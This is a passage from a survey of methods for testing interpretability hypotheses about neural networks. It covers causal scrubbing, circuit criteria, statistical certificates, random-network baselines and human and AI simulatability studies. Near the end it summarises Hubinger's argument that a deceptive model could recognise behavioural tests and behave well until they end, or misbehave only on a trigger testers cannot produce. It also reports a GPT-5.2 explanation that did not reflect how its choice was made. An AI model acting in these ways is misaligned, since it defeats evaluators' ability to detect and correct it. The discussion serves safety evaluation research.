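The experiments support this. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task, which they cannot perform. Sutter and colleagues also obtained near-perfect matches for the smallest models in Pythia, a family of open research models, although these small models are too weak to do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so a map's complexity gives some information about the network. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Linear maps avoid the trivial result but may miss information, since there is growing evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly. An interchange accuracy means little unless the researcher also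 reports which kind of map produced it.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which dates from 2022, turns the question around. If a hypothesis is right about which information matters, an experimenter should be able to scramble everything else without harming performance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, name it with interchange interventions as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. The procedure has five steps:

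1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of the components that matter, with a statement of what each one computes and where its output goes.
2. Pick an input from the dataset and work backwards from the model's output.
3. At each component that matters, pick a random second input for which the component should, according to the hypothesis, compute the same value. Use the activation from that input instead.
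4. At each component that supposedly does not matter, use the activation from any random input.
5. Finish the run, record the model's performance, and repeat for many inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head passes on only which name occurs twice. The experimenter may then replace the head's activation on the sentence about Mary and John with its activation on "John and Anna sat in the office; John passed a letter to", since John occurs twice in both. If the head also passes on whether the repeated name came first or second, the replacement will give later heads wrong information, and performance should fall.

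The replacements come from real inputs because an average, like a zero, may be a value that the component never produces.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct token a lower probability. The score places the scrubbed model's loss on a scale between two others:

Loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − original loss) × 100%

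The random loss is measured after shuffling the correct answers, so that the model's predictions are unrelated to them. If the original loss is 2.0, the random loss 6.0 and the scrubbed loss 2.8, the hypothesis recovers (6.0 − 2.8) ÷ (6.0 − 2.0) = 80%, which does not mean that it explains 80% of the mechanism. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100%. It also depends on the baseline, so if the random loss were 10.0, the same scrubbed model would score 90%. Barez and colleagues give a formula of the same form for replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Their baseline comes from ablation instead of shuffled answers, so percentages from the two procedures are not interchangeable.

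The easiest way for a poor hypothesis to score well is to claim very little. If, under a hypothesis, every component matters and no two inputs are equivalent, the experimenter cannot swap anything and the score is 100%. Researchers therefore need to report, along with the score, how much the hypothesis allowed them to swap.

Errors can also cancel out. For example, a hypothesis might wrongly dismiss two components, one that lowers the average loss by 0.3 and another that raises it by 0.3. Scrubbing both may leave the average unchanged and give the hypothesis a perfect score. This is a realistic danger because GPT-2 has negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. Comparing the losses on individual inputs would reveal many such errors, but to match well, a hypothesis would then also have to explain the model's random mistakes.

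A test can also miss an error because of its dataset. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, the doctors and the men in the training text are the same people, so the same sentences are equivalent under the hypotheses "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men". Both hypotheses therefore permit the same swaps and must receive the same score.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

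For circuits, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria in their study of GPT-2. All three compare performance after ablating parts of the network.

- A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when the experimenter ablates everything outside it. This is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense, because a circuit can match the model's performance while doing something different.
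- A circuit is complete if it keeps matching the model under further damage. For any subset of the circuit's components, removing the subset from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar performance.
- A circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts. For each component, there must be some set of other components whose removal makes the loss of this one matter.

The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the average difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit had support under the three criteria but also had gaps. Completeness is particularly hard to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and researchers can test only a sample.

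A small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the conflict between the criteria. The input is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating a part sets it to 0. Suppose the network also has an idle part, C, and that performance is the share of 1 inputs for which the network outputs 1.

| Proposed circuit | Performance alone | Complete? | Minimal? |
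|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | No. Without A, the circuit fails but the network still works | Yes |
| A and B | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | 100% | Yes | No |

All three circuits are equally faithful, so a researcher who wants the smallest faithful circuit will choose A or B alone and miss half of the mechanism. A simpler definition of minimality, under which removing any single part must hurt performance, would reject the correct circuit, which contains both A and B, because each can make up for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues' definition avoids this by letting the tester remove A first, so that removing B then hurts performance. This is how backup name movers can belong in a minimal circuit even though they normally do little.

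Making a circuit more complete in a real network tends to add components with smaller or rarer effects, and it becomes harder to show that each one is needed. Faithfulness can also conflict with completeness. Leaving out the negative name movers would raise a circuit's score on the task. If the circuit also lacked some helpful heads, its score could fall back towards the full model's, making the less complete circuit look more faithful.

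Barez and colleagues use a related pair of measures (they use the word "completeness" more loosely, for how much of a behaviour the components account for):

- Sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the intact model
- Necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ performance of the intact model)

In the miniature network, circuit A has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, because B can perform the whole task when A is removed. The circuit of A and B scores 1 on both. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each score with the scores of random sets containing the same number of components. If ablating 26 random heads did as much damage as ablating the proposed 26, a high necessity score would be no evidence for the circuit.

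Another measure is specificity, the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation lowers the score on the target task by 3 points and the scores on two control tasks by 1 point each, the specificity is 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Without this check, almost any component would look necessary if ablating it broke the model.

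### Statistical certificates

All of these scores are averages over a sample of inputs and interventions, and many papers report them without a margin of error. To address this, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Of the six circuits tested, all from earlier research, those that researchers had built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

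Researchers often check the score as results come in, for example after 100 interventions and again after 500, and stop when the answer seems clear. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the sample size in advance. If they recompute it after every batch and stop at a favourable moment, it will miss the true score more than 5% of the time.

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated after each test. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true average. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid because it holds no matter when or why the researcher stops testing. The researcher must first declare which score, between 0 and 1, is being averaged, and over which inputs and interventions.

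The protection makes the interval wider. In its simplest form, the method divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. After 2,000 tests, the interval extends about 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type with a fixed sample size.

A second form uses the betting idea behind e-values and is much more precise when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval excludes every value against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. In the GPT-2 experiments, these intervals extended only about 0.005 on either side of the estimate after 2,000 tests.

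For those experiments, Asiaee returned to the indirect-object task. Each test began with a corrupted prompt, on which the model no longer favours the right name. The experimenter then restored the activations of a few heads from the original prompt and measured recovery:

Recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (original score − corrupted score)

If the right name leads by 3 on the original prompt, by −1 on the corrupted one and by 2.8 after patching, recovery is (2.8 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.95. The table shows how many tests the betting method needed to certify that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

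| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 | Tests to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simpler method needed 1,875 tests to certify 0.90 for the 13 heads, and 2,000 tests were not enough to certify it for the three heads or the seven heads.

The three heads are name movers, which act at the end of the process. Their activations from the original prompt already contain the results of the earlier steps, so restoring them restores the answer whether or not the hypothesis about those steps is right. The result therefore doesn't show that three heads do nearly all the computation. The number is precise because of the certificate, but it is not a test of the whole circuit.

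In a further experiment, Asiaee treated reduced versions of a small handwritten-digit recognition network as explanations of the original and tested them with interchange interventions. One version kept the 256 most variable units of a 512-unit layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being included in the swap, this version's fidelity was 0.990, and 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90. With a 50% chance, its fidelity fell to 0.689, and none of the reduced versions reached 0.90. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without a description of the interventions used to measure it.

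Certified Interventional Fidelity also lets a tester concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that the average still reflects the declared mix of interventions. In practice, this did little to reduce the number of tests. To certify a borderline explanation at 0.90, plain random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests over five runs, while a sampler that learned from past failures needed 3,800. To show that a poor explanation was below 0.70, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the learning sampler needed 118.

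Asiaee states that a certificate covers only the chosen score and the declared inputs and interventions, and cannot show that the score captures the mechanism. Compact proofs replace sampling with a mathematical guarantee about performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider them promising in *Evaluating Explanations*.

### Random networks as a baseline

A high, precise score may mean nothing if a meaningless explanation would have scored just as high. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain regions tested found some that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this demonstration.

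The closest AI equivalent to the dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity in an fMRI study is a network with random weights, which has had no training and so cannot have learned any mechanism. If a method produces equally convincing explanations for a random network and a trained one, those explanations do not validate any claim about what the trained network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many random copies with the same architecture, and computes

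p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04.

One experiment tested whether probes could tell from the activations of BERT, an older Google language model, if a film review was positive. It used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained model with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but their results were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and it survived the random layers. Anyone who compared the probes only with guessing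 would have wrongly attributed all of this information to the trained model's layers.

Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features, then used the labels to judge which marked words activated each feature. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, and the gap was smaller for the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control condition in which the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise, so that the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred.

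The labels for the random models may have been correct. Random layers still keep different words apart, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "tasks" or "papers" and is easy to label. Heap and colleagues accept that such a feature may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. But a high average score is not evidence that a model has learned abstract concepts. A different measurement did distinguish the trained models, whose features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, from the random models, whose features still responded to only one or a few.

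In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature stands for. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They trained the autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, using 500 million tokens of text for each. If the standard measures detect meaningful features, a normal autoencoder should score much higher on them than these partly random ones.

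| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing specific facts by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it involves an intervention, not just a correlation. "Partly random" still leaves room for a good deal of learning, though, because in the version with limited movement, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point.

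An experiment with artificial data avoids this doubt. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and checked how many of them four autoencoder designs recovered. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

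These results show that certain scores are not enough to infer that sparse autoencoders or probes have found something real in a trained model. They don't prove that the methods find nothing real. A hypothesis can also beat a random network and still be wrong about the mechanism. The comparison takes little compute. According to the salmon paper, 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and many such comparisons need no retraining.

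The choice of what to randomise matters more than the number of copies. In another of the paper's experiments, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The model's learned embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers kept these embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The trained layers add some geographic information, but most of what the probes found was already in the embeddings.

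## Whether people can understand a hypothesis

Tests on a model's activations can support a hypothesis that hardly anyone can use. Researchers measure understandability in three ways: by the size of the hypothesis, by whether readers can use it to predict the model's behaviour, or by whether readers notice when the model makes mistakes.

### Size

Size is the easiest measure to use because it can be measured without testing readers. A judge counts a hypothesis's parts, its words, or its depth of nesting, meaning how many conditions sit inside other conditions. "The preview version uses more tables" has one part and no nesting. "The preview version uses more tables for comparisons, unless the user wants a short answer" has a condition with an exception inside it. The GPT-2 circuit has 26 parts in full and three in its usual summary.

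Two judges will agree on such counts, but some hypotheses are harder to read than others of the same size. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues asked people to apply sets of if-then rules and found that newly defined terms slowed readers down more than extra length did. Technical vocabulary can also make a short hypothesis hard to understand. Only a specialist can follow "S-inhibition heads suppress attention to the duplicated subject", although it is shorter than any version in plain English.

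Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, accept simplicity only as a proxy, because it ignores what any particular reader needs. Size is more useful as a warning than as a score, since a ten-word hypothesis may be as opaque as a very long one. (Length in bits also helps to rank rival hypotheses, which is a separate use.)

### Predicting the model's output

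Simulatability is how accurately someone with an explanation can predict the model's output. In a common version of the test, readers see the model's answer to one question and predict its answer to a related one. Some readers, or the same readers at an earlier stage, do this without the explanation. This control is essential because people can often guess what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

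Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled readers.

Explanations can improve people's predictions of a model's behaviour very little. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of an earlier answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 0.05. Mean confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 points across seven ways of writing the follow-up question, although the abstract describes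 a consistent improvement. Each of these figures is based on 100 questions, so a change of two points is two answers. The same people answered both times, so seeing the question again may explain part of the change.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that they did best when an explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question, and worse when it contained a vivid but irrelevant detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer used the comparison to infer what GPT-4 would say about police officers.

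If people predict a model's behaviour poorly from its account of itself, the account may be false or they may have misunderstood it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating an AI whose rule they knew. The AI sorted line charts into two classes by the shape of one region. As an explanation, the 200 participants saw a highlighted region that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on their group. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

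Participants predicted less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%, but a further drop to 55% made no difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements in an explanation's correctness may therefore not help readers. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Every group saw some highlighting, so the experiment measures the value of correctness, not of having an explanation at all.

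When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI had used, some who had predicted its decisions accurately described the wrong one. Pinto and Paquette had anticipated a similar problem with their own test, in which people compare a grid of a student's actions with the patterns that a small network has learned to detect. Someone could match the coloured squares without knowing what the network is for. High simulatability is therefore evidence that a reader can use a hypothesis, but it does not guarantee that the reader understands it.

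Few studies have given laypeople information from inside a language model. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people predicted how a chatbot would behave from the instructions that defined its character, then talked to it and judged its behaviour. Some saw a chart of the model's scores on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree). To score a trait, the researchers averaged the model's activations when it showed the trait and subtracted the average when it showed the opposite. The difference is a direction, and the score measures how far the current activations extend along it.

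People with a chart did better than people without one by 0.36 standard deviations, a modest effect, and were less overconfident. People did better with a chart that changed after every message than with a fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. The chart's scores closely matched the intended strength of each trait on test prompts. But if the same scores also served as the answer key, part of the improvement came from reading the chart rather than understanding the chatbot.

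People do much worse when they have to infer a mechanism from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg removed sentences from such texts one at a time and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They showed 80 graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which changed the later sentence when removed. Across 50 questions, participants picked the right one 29% of the time, against 25% by chance, and nobody reached 50%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

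The test is demanding. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which carries no information about the problem. The result shows that readers cannot tell which sentence steers the next one, though they might do better at identifying the steps that the final answer depends on. Readers answered correctly 37.8% of the time for text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for text from Qwen-3.

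### AI models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use another language model in place of a human reader. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models this way, using 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical pair asked whether each of two patients had heart disease, where the patients differed in one or two details. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

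Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The explanation was easy to understand, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

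These gains are much larger than the one Hong and Roth found for people, although the tasks differ. In a closer comparison within their own study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI reader by about 30 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the AI reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match about half. An AI reader's score is therefore poor evidence about human understanding.

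AI readers can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied models that sort texts into classes, such as biographies by profession. They chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. A reader that ignored the model and always gave the correct class would score 50%. But AI readers that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, so they shared at least 40% of the model's mistakes. In one test on dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method described "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "scholarship" and "professor". The average score was 0.712 with either method.

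Poché and colleagues showed that replacing class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the reader needs the explanation, creates another shortcut. They wrote an empty explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real explanation method. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing more of the model's errors and using several AI readers.

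Fluent writing does not necessarily help an AI reader either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a plain template listing the most influential sentences was substantially more useful for prediction than a language model's fluent rewrite. The template carried more of the information the reader needed.

### When the reader's inference matches the model's

A simulatability experiment tests a sample of inputs. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn the same idea into a definition that covers all of them. A model m is interpretable to a user if, for every input x,

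τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms, and h is the user's own inference. The user can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and work out the answer unaided. Both methods must give the same answer, a property Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance.

Suppose a model receives two unlabelled numbers that describe a picture of a zero or a one. The user translates the first number as "is it a one?", the second as "is it red?" and the output as "is it even?". For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which the user translates as "even". The user can also translate the input as "not a one and not red", conclude that the picture shows a zero, and so answer "even" without using the model's output. The model is fully interpretable to this user if the two answers match for every possible input, and partly interpretable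 if they match for only some.

The definition resembles causal abstraction, with the user's reasoning in place of the high-level model. But it only compares the user's answers with the AI model's, and includes no interventions. A user who reaches the same answers for different reasons would pass, and so would an AI reader that makes the same mistakes as the model.

Checking the definition fully is impossible for all but tiny models. A model with D yes-or-no inputs has 2ᴰ possible input combinations, and agreement on some of them doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

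Concepts can make the check manageable. If everything that matters for the output passes through ten yes-or-no concepts, such as "red" or "even", there are only 1,024 combinations to test. Barbiero and colleagues proved that this kind of shortcut is available only if the concepts are fewer than the inputs and keep all the information the task needs, and the output depends on the inputs only through the concepts. The translation between the user's words and the model's concepts must also be sound, meaning that a word and its matching concept apply to the same objects. For example, translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it into "unum" ("one") is not. These are strong assumptions for a language model's open-ended replies, so in practice researchers go back to testing a sample.

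### Spotting the model's mistakes

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model needs to know when to overrule it, but seldom needs to predict its output, which is already on the screen. Barez therefore proposes, in the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, to judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors. Suppose a model advises against surgery for a 72-year-old. If the explanation shows that age outweighed strong vital signs, the doctor can see that the advice is wrong for this patient.

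Barez suggests three measures: the share of known errors that experts catch, how quickly they catch them, and how often they reject a correct output. The last is necessary because an expert who rejected everything would catch every error. An experiment would compare how well experts do with the explanation, with the model's own account of its reasoning, with a heat map, and with no explanation.

The closest experiment so far used laypeople. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems each, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers. The gap in the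 table below, calculated from the published figures, measures how well each group told right answers from wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |
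| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. Every group given an explanation had a wider gap between how often it accepted right and wrong answers than the group given none. But participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful, and they accepted more wrong answers with it than with no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and most of the differences could be due to chance.

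An explanation can help people catch errors without being a true hypothesis about the model. In this study, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for and against the answer after seeing it. Those arguments describe the problem, not what happened inside DeepSeek-R1, so researchers still have to test their faithfulness separately.

Knowing something about how a system works may help people check it. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people used an AI writing assistant after reading a description of either how it works (structural) or what it does (functional). Of the suggestions people accepted, 11% contained grammatical errors in the structural group and 22% in the functional group. The effect size was 0.83, which is large by convention, but each group had only 24 people.

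Persuasive explanations do not seem to help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average or their confidence better matched to their accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or only the prediction.

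### The feeling of understanding

Asking readers whether they understand a hypothesis is an easy but unreliable test, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants gave lower ratings after writing out, step by step, how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts or procedures, so readers' reports may be especially unreliable for mechanistic hypotheses.

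People also prefer simple causes. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Lombrozo described patients with two symptoms that might come from one disease or from two. Participants favoured the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to accept two. The preference disappeared when the probabilities clearly supported two diseases. A reader with the same habit would be too quick to accept that one neuron or feature causes a behaviour, even in a network with backup components like GPT-2's.

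Irrelevant technical detail can make a bad explanation more satisfying. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant statements about the brain to some of them. Laypeople and neuroscience students found the explanations with these statements more satisfying, especially when the explanations were bad, but experts did not. Mentioning attention heads and activations could plausibly have a similar effect on readers who don't work with them.

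In recent experiments with AI explanations, people's own ratings were often a poor guide to their accuracy. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they rated DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning as helpful, and 66.7% when they rated it unhelpful. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, which a reader in real life cannot know. Levy and colleagues found no relation between how well people expected to do and how well they did.

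Explanations can also make AI readers more confident without clearly making them more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted another model's output. They were right 35.8% of the time without an explanation and 39.2% of the time with technical data and a written explanation, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Their average stated confidence still rose from 3.33 to 3.92.

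Ratings of clarity, satisfaction or confidence do not measure whether readers understand a hypothesis, so a formal criterion needs a task with a right answer. Asking readers to write out the mechanism before rating themselves, as Rozenblit and Keil did, should at least make their ratings more modest.

### Whose understanding counts

Researchers can choose the audience for a test by asking who will act on the explanation. As Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a developer can use a description of the mechanism to change the model. A clinician needs to know which features of the patient led to a diagnosis, and a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system behaves.

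Expertise in a subject does not always help people understand how a model handles it. Experts in Weisberg's study were not swayed by the irrelevant neuroscience, but in Levy and colleagues' experiment neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI made people better at tracing a model's reasoning.

Researchers can also measure whether an explanation uses concepts that specialists already know. The FIX benchmark (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) does this for cosmology, psychology and medicine. Explanation methods often divide an input into groups of features, such as regions of an image. FIX scores how closely these groups match specialists' concepts, such as clusters and voids in maps of the universe's mass. The methods its developers tested produced groups that matched these concepts poorly.

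An explanation's fit with expert concepts is a reasonable measure of how easily a specialist can understand it, but this fit can conflict with faithfulness. Pinto and Paquette call an explanation plausible if it agrees with human intuition, and they regard plausibility as a condition for understanding. They also note that a faithful but implausible explanation may reveal a fault in the model. For example, if a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the true hypothesis will fit no medical concept, but the doctor urgently needs to know it. Plausibility should therefore never count as evidence that a hypothesis is true.

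When one AI system monitors another, the monitor is the reader that matters, so its accuracy is the right thing to measure. But it is a mistake to use that accuracy to estimate what people understand.

### A standard for demonstrated understanding

Experiments on readers test one explanation at a time. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes a broader test for developers. Before releasing a powerful model, they would have to show that they understand what kind of model they have trained and why training produced it. He argues that this is needed because a deceptive model could recognise a behavioural test and act well until it ended. His proposal would keep behavioural tests and require more understanding as models become more capable.

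Hubinger wants the standard to let developers demonstrate understanding by any method, such as mechanistic interpretability or an analysis of training, so that it still applies when techniques change. The understanding would have to be deep enough to reveal dangerous failures. He admits that nobody knows how to prove that it is, and he criticises the existing proposals for doing so.

As already mentioned, a hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing by calling every component relevant. The method also requires hypotheses of a particular form, and it measures average performance on a chosen set of inputs, whereas safety depends on the worst case. A reply to Hubinger's post describes how researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to fix some of these problems. They penalised larger explanations and let an adversary look for supposedly irrelevant parts of the model that changed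 its predictions.

In an auditing game, investigators try to find differences or hidden flaws in a set of models. Hubinger objects that success shows how good the investigators' tools are, not how well a developer understands one particular model.

Prediction is the most natural candidate for a test of understanding, since it is simulatability on a larger scale, but a developer could predict a model's behaviour without gaining any understanding of it, by training a similar model and watching what that one does. Success at predicting behaviour on ordinary tasks may also fail to carry over to the case that matters. A deceptive model might misbehave only when given a signal that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

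Hubinger's follow-up comments suggest two partial tests. In one, outsiders find a fault and the developer must fix it only by removing examples from the training data. A developer can suppress a fault without understanding it by adding corrective examples, but choosing which examples to remove requires knowing what the model learned from them. Hubinger concedes that retraining a leading model for every fault would be too expensive, so the test would need a cheaper approximation.

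The other test is whether developers can explain each failure after it happens. A developer that could explain every past failure exactly would meet a high standard, but the test comes too late if the first serious failure is irreversible. Explaining a known failure is also easier than foreseeing one. A stricter version would require the developer to use each explanation to predict new failures, and outsiders could check those predictions.

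## Whether a hypothesis can be passed on intact

Outsiders checking what a developer's explanation predicts have to work from what the developer wrote down, which may be less than the developer knows. Researchers who have spent weeks reading the texts that activate a feature have a fairly exact sense of when it will be active next. If they publish only the label "refusal", readers can't tell whether the feature responds to a model's refusals or to the requests that cause them, so the label doesn't fully communicate the researchers' hypothesis.

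### The receiver test

A receiver test measures how much of a hypothesis is lost when the sender, who formed it, writes it down for a receiver. The receiver sees only that text and uses it to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts or to write prompts that bring the behaviour out. The sender does the same task, and the difference between their scores is the loss. Simulatability experiments compare readers with and without an explanation. A receiver test adds the sender's score, which shows how well the task can be done with the original hypothesis.

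Here is an example with invented numbers. A sender who has studied the Gemini preview predicts whether its replies will contain a table, and is right for 90% of 200 new prompts. People who have read nothing about the model are right for 60%. The sender writes "the preview version uses more tables", and a receiver who reads this gets 66% right. The loss is 24 points. The share of the sender's advantage that survived is

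(receiver − no text) ÷ (sender − no text) = (66 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 20%

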